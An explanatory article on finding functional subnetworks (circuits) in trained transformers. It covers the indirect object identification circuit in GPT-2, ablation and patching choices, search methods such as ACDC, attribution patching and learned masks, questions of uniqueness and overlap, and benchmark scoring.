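# Identifying functional subnetworks in trained neural networks: uniqueness, measurement and evidence

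## What a functional subnetwork is and what it means to identify one

A functional subnetwork is a subset of a trained neural network's parts, or of the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. A language model, for example, uses one set of weights to finish sentences, add numbers and recall capitals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such models work internally, try to find out which parts carry out which task, and they often find a small set that does a task well. This doesn't show that no other set would do it equally well, but the field mostly assumed so, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues pointed out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

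The answer matters in practice because switching off the part of a model that produces an unwanted behaviour does little good if another part can produce it too. Similarly, a monitor attached to one pathway will miss activity in another.

### The network as a graph

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, and two kinds of component write to it: attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey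 of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer and $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. (The formula omits normalisation, a rescaling step.) Since every component only adds, the model's final state is the input vector plus everything that heads and MLP blocks have written along the way.

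One can redraw that sum as a graph. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, do so for a model with a single layer, two heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, and one MLP block $f$:

$$x_1 = x_0 + h_1(x_0) + h_2(x_0) + f\big(x_0 + h_1(x_0) + h_2(x_0)\big)$$

The nodes of the computational graph are the input, the two heads, the MLP block and the output. An edge runs from one node to another wherever the first node's output forms part of what the second receives, so even this small example has nine edges. Cutting the edge from $h_1$ to the MLP block changes the last term to $f(x_0 + h_2(x_0))$ but keeps the head's direct contribution to the output. Deleting the node $h_1$ removes that contribution as well. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has about 32,500 edges, according to counts in *All Circuits Lead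 to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers define nodes at different sizes. Some use whole attention heads and MLP blocks, while others use the individual neurons inside an MLP block, and this choice can change the results considerably. The term "circuit" also has several meanings. Yu and colleagues found it used for collections of attention heads, sets of edges, groups of interpretable features, and the separable calculations inside one head.

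### The running example

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a dataset of inputs with correct answers, together with a score for the output on each input. The most widely used task is indirect object identification (IOI), which comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A model given "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".

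Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. A model assigns each candidate next token a raw number, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small favoured the right name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

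Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has already occurred. Others pass that signal on, which steers attention away from the repeated name, and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers left the MLP blocks intact, although removing every MLP block after the first layer destroys the ability. The "IOI circuit" of later papers is therefore a set of heads inside a model whose MLP blocks still run.

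### Switching off everything else

To test whether a set of components does a task, a researcher has to intervene on the rest of the network, called the set's complement. Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, which can be zero, the component's average output over some reference inputs, or its output on a different input.

The choice of replacement value can reverse the conclusion about whether a component carries task information. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset, in which case a zero removes more than task information. They instead used average outputs over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the repeated name. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much this matters in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight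 language model. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the same 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin did not change. The model depends on their nearly constant output, but there is no evidence that this output carries information about any particular capital.

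Activation patching is similar to ablation but more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the usual procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment finds components that handle the landmark, but not those that only detect that the text is English.

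These conventions lead to two kinds of subnetwork. Researchers test a circuit by filling the rest of the network with stand-in activations, often from another input. A sheaf, a term Yu and colleagues introduced, must also perform the task alone, with everything outside it set to zero, which is much harder. Their definition covers individual weights as well as edges, while Chen and colleagues use only edges. When Yu and colleagues set the rest of GPT-2 to zero, an IOI circuit found by ACDC, an automated search method, picked the right name 51.6% of the time, about chance. Their own sheaf scored 100% with 2% of the edges and a similar share of the weights. They conclude that a circuit that can't run by itself is rarely worth finding. The objection, which Wang and colleagues raised, is that zero is an arbitrary value and a network full of zeros may be in a state that training never prepared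 it for. Both conventions are defensible, but a result about uniqueness under one may not hold under the other.

### What counts as a good subnetwork

Faithfulness is how closely a subnetwork $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the full model $M$. One of the measures that Shi and colleagues give, for a score $s$, is

$$F(M,C) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\big|\,s(M(x),y) - s(C(x),y)\,\big|$$

the average gap between the two scores, so that lower is better. Wang and colleagues instead took the gap between the two averages, which lets errors on different sentences cancel. By that measure their 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. A cut-down version, without the backup heads and without the heads that push against the right name, came within 0.1. Two nested answers were thus both faithful, and the authors preferred the larger one on other grounds.

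Sufficiency means that the subnetwork alone can produce the behaviour, and necessity means that the model loses the behaviour without it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that neither property implies the other. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not recover the output. If either input is enough, restoring one recovers the output, and corrupting just one has no visible effect. Transformers contain structures of this second kind. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads take over name-moving after a researcher ablates the usual heads, which is an instance of self-repair.

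Patching can also overstate a component's role. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head and a later neuron. Restoring the neuron's value alone is sufficient to recover the answer, even though the neuron couldn't produce it without the head, because the restored value already includes the head's contribution.

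Wang and colleagues recognized that a circuit can be faithful and still omit redundant parts of the model. For example, if a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines them by OR, each circuit is faithful on its own, but an account of the model should include both. Their completeness criterion therefore requires that, for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the circuit without $K$ and the full model without $K$ should perform similarly. Sheaf research uses "completeness" for a simpler condition, that the rest of the model should perform no better than chance.

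Finally, a subnetwork is minimal if no part can be removed without loss, but this condition can be more or less strict. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish several versions using a Boolean network that has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and combines six components by exclusive-or. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$; $v_2$ and $v_3$ each output $x_1$; $v_4$ and $v_5$ each output $x_1 \oplus x_2$; $v_6$ always outputs 0. The whole network computes $x_2$. The subset $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ also computes $x_2$ and stops doing so if any single component is removed, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which still computes $x_2$. The pair $\{v_2, v_4\}$ meets a stricter condition because no smaller subset of it computes $x_2$, yet it is twice the size of the smallest solution, $\{v_1\}$. The term "minimal circuit" in a paper may refer to any of these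 versions. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that many circuits are reported without a claim of minimality.

### Identifiability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, determine a single value for its parameters. For example, in the model $y = (a + b)x$, measurements of $x$ and $y$ determine the sum $a + b$, but no number of measurements can distinguish $a = 1, b = 2$ from $a = 3, b = 0$. If we assume $b = 0$, then $a$ becomes identifiable.

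Méloux and colleagues applied the idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. For subnetworks, the trained model and the task correspond to the data, the criteria of the previous pages (faithfulness, minimality and so on) correspond to the assumptions, and the subnetwork is the unknown. The analogy is imperfect because a statistician lacks information about the world, whereas an interpretability researcher can read every weight and rerun the model at will. When two subnetworks satisfy all the criteria, choosing between them requires a further criterion, because repeating the same tests more carefully will not decide the matter.

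Different explanations count against identifiability only if they are incompatible. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but posit different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. A description in terms of heads and another in terms of neurons can both be right because they are at different levels of simplification.

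The number of subnetworks can also differ from the number of mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) objects to the singular phrase "the IOI circuit" and reports that search methods recover structurally distinct circuits that implement the same computation. Conversely, a single faithful circuit can blend several mechanisms if a model processes examples under one task label in different ways, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

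### Five questions that people run together

1. Does a small sufficient subnetwork exist?
2. Is it the only one?
3. If there are several, do they share a core, meaning parts common to all of them, or at least to most?
4. Does a search return the same subnetwork each time?
5. Is the subnetwork specific to its task, or does it matter as much for others?

One good example settles whether a small subnetwork exists. It leaves uniqueness untouched, because ruling out alternatives takes a proof or a complete list, while refuting uniqueness takes just one more example. Yavuz's second experiment shows how far apart the two can lie. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from one question into another changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba, along with the answers to many similar riddles. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two groups within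 the 12, with no neuron in common, each had it alone. (What these groups suffice for is changing an answer, which is a weaker thing than working it out.)

The stability of a search's results depends partly on the search method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in different but equivalent examples of a concept can yield a substantially different circuit, which might reflect real alternatives in the network or only a noisy method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines specificity along with consistency, the recurrence of the same parts across examples of a task. The results depended on node size. Circuits made of whole components were consistent but not specific, since most of them contained the same MLP blocks whatever the task. The reverse was true of circuits made of neurons.

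### A network with three connections

Suppose three parallel connections, A, B and C, add 2, 2 and 0.5 to a score, and the network succeeds when the score exceeds 1. There are eight subsets to try.

| Connections kept | Score | Succeeds | Score of the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no | 4.5 |
| A | 2 | yes | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | yes | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | no | 4 |
| A, B | 4 | yes | 0.5 |
| A, C | 2.5 | yes | 2 |
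| B, C | 2.5 | yes | 2 |
| A, B, C | 4.5 | yes | 0 |

A and B are each a small sufficient subnetwork. Neither is necessary, because the network still scores 2.5 when only one of them is removed. They tie even under the strongest form of minimality, which requires the smallest size of all. Because they share no components, there is no core in the strict sense. A and B form a core in the looser sense, since each appears in four of the six successful subsets and C appears in only three.

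Suppose a search tests connections one at a time in alphabetical order and removes each one if the network can still do the task without it. It removes A, keeps B, removes C, and returns B. Because it returns B on every run, a researcher who mistook repeatability for uniqueness would wrongly conclude that B is the only subnetwork that can do the task. The same search in reverse order returns A just as reliably. The table provides no evidence about specificity because it covers only one task.

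Whether A and B tie depends on the criteria. If the complement must also fail, the only smallest answer is A and B together. Requiring a score within 1 of the full network's 4.5 gives the same pair. Hadad and colleagues prove a general link between sufficient subnetworks and the parts that must be removed to disable the network, for criteria under which adding parts never makes a passing subnetwork fail. They define a blocking set as a set of parts whose removal leaves no sufficient subnetwork. The smallest blocking set is then the smallest set that shares at least one part with every sufficient subnetwork, and the smallest sufficient subnetwork is the smallest set that shares at least one part with every blocking set. In the example, the smallest blocking set is A and B together. Someone who wants to know how little the network can run on should report A or B, while someone who wants to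 disable it needs the pair.

### Measuring overlap

To compare two subnetworks, researchers divide the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either. The result is the overlap, also known as intersection over union (IoU) or the Jaccard index:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(S,T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

It runs from 0 for disjoint sets, such as A and B above, to 1 for identical ones.

A low figure means little until one knows what chance would give. Let each of two random subsets contain a fraction $p$ of all edges. An edge falls in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$, so in a large graph the overlap should come out near

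$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

The expected overlap between two random subsets of a network, measured as intersection divided by union, depends on their density. For sparse subsets it is roughly half the density, so two random selections of 4% of the edges overlap by about 2%. Two random halves of a network overlap by about a third. Such high chance overlap matters for circuits made of large components, where a few nodes may be a big share of the total.

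The measure can miss similarities between subnetworks. A subnetwork of 100 edges that lies wholly inside one of 1,000 has an overlap of just 10% with it, and two subnetworks that pass through all the same nodes by different edges have an overlap of zero. The chance figure is also somewhat too low as a baseline. A working subnetwork must connect input to output, which random edges mostly do not, so two working subnetworks could share edges simply because many routes run through the same few points.

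### One place or many

Much of this research assumes that each function of a network sits in a unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. (A material is anisotropic if its properties vary with direction; here the term means that a function is concentrated in some parts of the network rather than spread evenly.) They find the assumption in the wording of Wang and colleagues, who set out to identify the subgraph responsible for a task, and in later papers on automated search. They also find it in benchmarks that score a search against one known answer or reward it for finding smaller circuits.

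Few people have argued outright that each capability has a unique subnetwork, though people often talk as if it did. Attributing this hypothesis to Wang and colleagues is a little unfair, since so much of their paper is about redundancy. Shi and colleagues test the circuit hypothesis, which holds that small subnetworks carry out a model's capabilities. This is a weaker claim because it allows dozens of subnetworks for the same capability.

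There are still decent reasons for the habit. Networks keep working after heavy pruning, and the lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains small ones that can match it when trained alone. Méloux and colleagues cite both in support of the idea that a sparse part of a network performs the computation. Both suggest that such a part exists but don't show that it is unique. The heads in the IOI circuit also have distinct, recognisable functions, much as one would expect of a mechanism with a definite location. And there is no obvious reason for training to produce the same mechanism twice. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules, though they added that redundancy is more likely when one looks at a narrow part of what the model learned to do.

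The opposing view is that computation in these networks is distributed and redundant. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others described how a network can represent a concept across many units. A related, more recent idea is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated features. Training may also favour redundancy. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so discourages the network from depending on any one part. Chen and colleagues argue that the number of possible subgraphs grows so fast with model size that many of them should reach the same answer in different ways, and they report finding such subnetworks, with little overlap, for IOI and other tasks.

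A function can be distributed across connections without being redundant. Suppose ten connections each add 0.11 to a score that must exceed 1. Together they reach 1.1, but any nine of them reach only 0.99. All ten contribute equally, and the only sufficient subnetwork is the full set.

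## How researchers search for subnetworks

A network with three edges has eight subsets of edges, few enough to test them all. GPT-2 small, with about 32,500 edges, has $2^{32{,}500}$ subsets, a number almost 10,000 digits long. Researchers therefore take shortcuts, and if several subnetworks would pass the same test, the shortcut determines which one they find.

### Tracing by hand

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backwards from the model's output using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only a chosen destination. The change could pass through the residual stream and MLP blocks on the way, but not through other heads. Everything after the destination was recomputed as usual. If the logit difference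 dropped, the destination was using information about the names from that head.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused the largest drop when the output logits were the destination. These heads, called name movers, gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. To check that name movers copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed names through each head's weights and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then made the name movers the destination, found four heads that influence where the name movers attend, and repeated the process, working back towards the input.

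| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | push against the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | detect the repetition and where the name first occurred |
| Backup name movers | 8 | take over if the name movers are gone |

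The circuit had 87% faithfulness but did much worse on the completeness test, which compares it with the full model after the same heads are removed from both. A greedy search found a set of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart in logit difference, a large gap given that the intact model's logit difference is 3.56.

Testing a prediction on the intact model gives the account better support. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, a passage that repeats both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result is evidence about the model's strategy, but it doesn't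 show whether another set of heads could also carry out that strategy.

### ACDC: remove edges one at a time

Tracing the circuit took a lot of human judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the part of the work that consists of patching things away. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the full graph $G$ and a copy $H$ that it will prune. It visits the nodes from output to input. For each edge $e$ entering a node, it replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted input, and deletes the edge permanently if

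$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher picks, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the pruned model's next-token probabilities $p_H$ are from the full model's $p_G$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_t p_G(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_G(t \mid x)}{p_H(t \mid x)}$$

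The threshold limits the damage from each deletion, not the total. A thousand deletions could together add almost $1000\,\tau$.

Each edge costs one run through the dataset, so 100 sentences on GPT-2 small take up to 3.25 million forward passes. (A forward pass is one run of the model on one input.)

ACDC got its best result on the Greater-Than task, where a model has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which belonged to a circuit that researchers had already found by hand. On IOI, it tended to miss the negative name movers. Conmy and colleagues caution against treating circuits found by hand as ground truth. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, and it probably includes some irrelevant edges and omits some important ones.

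ACDC never reconsiders a deletion, so the order in which it tests connections can affect the result, as it did in the three-connection example. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results in one experiment on a real transformer. A newer system, *MechRL* (2026), replaces the fixed sweep with an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), but it also outputs a single sparse subgraph.

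### Estimating every edge at once

Measuring each edge's effect exactly takes a lot of computation, even without ACDC's sequence of deletions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put this at two forward passes per edge per sample, or 6.5 million passes for 100 sentences on GPT-2 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects with calculus. Let $a_u(x)$ be the output of node $u$ on the original input and $a_u(x')$ its output on the corrupted one. Let $L$ be the score of interest, such as the logit difference, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input of node $v$, which gives the rate at which $L$ responds to small changes there. The estimated effect of patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

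$$S(u \to v) = \big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(x)$$

This is the size of the change multiplied by the slope. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slopes for all edges at once. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. That makes 300 passes for 100 sentence pairs.

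Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that EAP identified circuits better than ACDC. This surprised them because EAP only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes. They recommended using EAP to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

A slope can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose $L = \min(a, 1)$, and patching lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. The true effect is a fall of 1. But the slope at $a = 3$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) instead averages the slope over $m$ points on the way from the corrupted input to the original:

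$$S_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = \big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

The intermediate points blend the two inputs' token vectors, though another version blends activations inside the model. In the example, the slope is 1 over a third of the path and 0 over the rest, so the average slope is 1/3. Multiplying it by −3 gives −1, the right answer. This method needs $m$ backward passes per pair instead of one.

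*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that the smallest plain EAP circuit for IOI to include at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. EAP also did badly on subject–verb agreement, probably because it left out one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block. A subnetwork can therefore contain nearly all the right parts and still not work, so measuring its overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute for testing what it does.

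Both methods score each edge as if it were the only one to change, so they miss redundancy. Measuring each edge's effect exactly wouldn't fix this. In the three-connection network, removing A, B or C alone never makes the network fail. If the score records only success or failure, all three connections have an effect of zero, even though removing A and B together makes the network fail.

### From pruning to learned masks

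Researchers were pruning neural networks, or removing parts of them, long before they began looking for circuits. In 1989, Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published a method for removing weights. Most later work on pruning has aimed to make networks smaller and faster. Some early researchers hoped that pruning would also make networks easier to understand, but Conmy and colleagues judge that progress toward this has been limited.

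The best-known result is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and trained the smaller network. On image classification, networks with less than a fifth of the original weights could match the full network's accuracy. This shows that a sparse network can learn the task, but not which weights the original network relied on, because the remaining weights were retrained and ended up with different values.

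In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues took networks with random weights, which can't classify anything, and found subnetworks in them that classified images well without any training of the weights. Because the ability came from selecting the weights, a search that can choose among millions of them can create a mechanism as well as find an existing one.

Circuit searches face the same risk. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two older methods on networks whose weights they had reset to remove the trained ability. The older methods were Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask, and a ranking of heads by their gradients. All three came closer to the target on trained networks, so their results do depend on what the network learned. But when removed parts were set to zero, both older methods also made progress toward the target on the reset networks. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign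 that these methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

A learned mask attaches a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1 to each edge. The edge then carries

$$m_e\,a + (1 - m_e)\,\tilde{a}$$

where $a$ is its normal value and $\tilde a$ the replacement. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the mask. In Edge Pruning, a 2024 method by Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues, $\tilde a$ is an average or a value from a corrupted input, so the result is a circuit. In DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, $\tilde a$ is zero and the result is a sheaf.

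The final mask has to be all zeros and ones, and gradient descent can't move through a yes-or-no choice. DiscoGP gets around this with a Gumbel-sigmoid relaxation. Chen and colleagues write it as follows, with $l_e$ the adjustable number for edge $e$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ random draws between 0 and 1, and $T$ a temperature:

$$s_e = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\left(l_e - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

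The method keeps the edge if $s_e$ exceeds 1/2. It computes gradients as if it had used the smooth value $s_e$ without rounding it to 0 or 1, a technique called straight-through estimation. The random term's distribution makes the chance of keeping an edge exactly $\sigma(l_e)$, so the method keeps an edge with $l_e = 0$ in half of the draws and one with $l_e = 2$ in 88% of them.

Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

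$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\sigma(l_e) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}$$

The fidelity loss grows when the subnetwork stops doing the task as the full model does. The sparsity loss is the expected share of edges kept. The completeness loss grows when the complement can still do the task. This matters for uniqueness because it discourages leaving a second working copy outside the subnetwork. In the three-connection network, it would favour A and B together over either alone. The researcher chooses the weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_c$, and can add a further penalty to discourage the search from returning a subnetwork already found.

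Training a mask accounts for how edges act together, because the loss depends on the whole set of edges. The number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges, but training takes thousands of steps. A mask of a different size usually requires another training run.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, remove the need for separate runs. Each component $i$ has a score $s_i$. Every training step draws a random budget $k$ and finds the shift $c_k$ that makes the mask values add up to it:

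$$m_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i m_i = k$$

Because the same scores have to work for every circuit size, training produces a ranking whose top entries form a circuit of any desired size. Running two older mask methods across all the sizes in a benchmark took about 50 times as much compute. Arora and colleagues also prove that the first step of this training gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients, which connects learned masks to gradient scores.

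A ranking restricts which circuits can be found, because each circuit must contain all the smaller ones. The best subnetwork of ten edges may not be part of the best subnetwork of twenty.

| Method | What it evaluates | Cost for 100 sentence pairs on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | each edge alone | 6.5 million forward passes |
| ACDC | each edge, given earlier deletions | up to 3.25 million forward passes |
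| EAP | a slope for each edge | 200 forward and 100 backward passes |
| EAP-IG | a slope averaged over $m$ points | $100m$ backward passes, plus forward passes |
| Learned mask | the whole set kept | thousands of training steps per mask |

### The choice of unit

All these methods require researchers to decide what counts as a part. Wang and colleagues chose heads at particular token positions, and ACDC uses edges. Keeping a head means keeping every edge that leaves it, so a test of heads is easier to pass than a test of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two tests on circuits that ACDC had found for a copying task. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept all the outgoing edges of each node in the circuit rather than only the edges ACDC had selected. A circuit reported as a short list of edges can therefore score well because the test kept many edges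 that are not on the list.

Some methods search over smaller units. DiscoGP can prune individual weights as well as edges, and *S^3martCirc* (2026) searches attention heads and MLP neurons together while learning what role each plays. Other researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions called features. They hope each feature stands for one concept, and they then look for circuits made of these features.

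Circuits made of features vary widely in faithfulness. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical reading, and its feature circuits scored from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 means a match with the full model. The highest-scoring circuit favoured one reading more than three times as strongly as the full model did, probably because it lacked many features that favour the other reading. The lowest-scoring circuit needed many more features.

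### The choice of replacement

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices that go into measuring faithfulness. Researchers choose how to divide the network into units, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to substitute, and which token positions to intervene on. They also choose whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of these choices.

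The IOI circuit's published score of 87% was measured by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads with average values at specific token positions. A retest varied these choices. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the median score to well over 100%. Using values from individual sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause than when it came second.

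The score also depended on whether averaging or division came first. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the score is 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real data, dividing first also gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

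The choice of replacement value can change which edges belong to a circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer's weights. Their program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input preserves the position information, so the edge is unnecessary, but replacing it with zero removes that information and makes the edge essential.

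Conmy and colleagues searched this network by replacing activations with values from other inputs. They then compared the results with the edges the network needs when activations are replaced with zeros, and their methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both the search and the comparison, all three methods recovered the known circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the replacement value is part of the task's definition. Researchers should use zeros if they want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model expect a name at all, and averages if they want to know only how it picks between two names. Finding two different circuits under different replacements is therefore weak evidence against uniqueness, because each may be the only right answer to its own question. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, notes that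 changing the replacement can also reverse the ranking of search methods.

### The choice of target

Researchers also have to choose which aspects of the model's output the subnetwork should reproduce. The logit difference compares only two tokens. In IOI sentences, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, but a circuit could match the model's logit difference perfectly while ranking "the" above both names. KL divergence compares the full distribution over next tokens, so a circuit scores well only if its probabilities for the names and for other tokens are close to the model's.

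Negative name movers, for example, lower the logit difference, so a search designed to keep it high is likely to drop them. Conmy and colleagues never recovered these heads when ACDC targeted the logit difference. They did recover them with KL divergence, but only at very small thresholds, which keep many more edges. Neither target was best on every task. KL divergence worked better on IOI, while a task-specific score did well on a task about completing Python documentation.

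### How the benchmark scores circuits

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes most of these choices so that researchers can compare methods. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Removed parts take their values from a counterfactual input, one altered so that the right answer changes. For a circuit $C$, the full model $N$ and the empty circuit $\varnothing$, with $m$ the logit difference, faithfulness is

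$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

so the empty circuit gets 0 and the full model gets 1.

A method submits circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness at size $k$, the benchmark computes two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, as is a lower integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), but the two metrics can disagree badly. Circuits that match the model at every size have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Circuits with twice the model's logit difference at every size have a CPR of 2 and a CMD of 1. These circuits score better on CPR than the ones that match the model, but worse on CMD than a random ranking of edges, which gets about 0.75. Neither metric depends on which edges a circuit contains, so two circuits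 with no edge in common can get the same score.

Among the first methods tested, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. A 2025 competition added eight methods from three teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging three gradient methods with a learned mask gave the strongest CPR. Another team recomputed edge scores on resampled data and discarded edges whose sign kept changing, which gave especially strong CMD. The organisers declared no clear winner.

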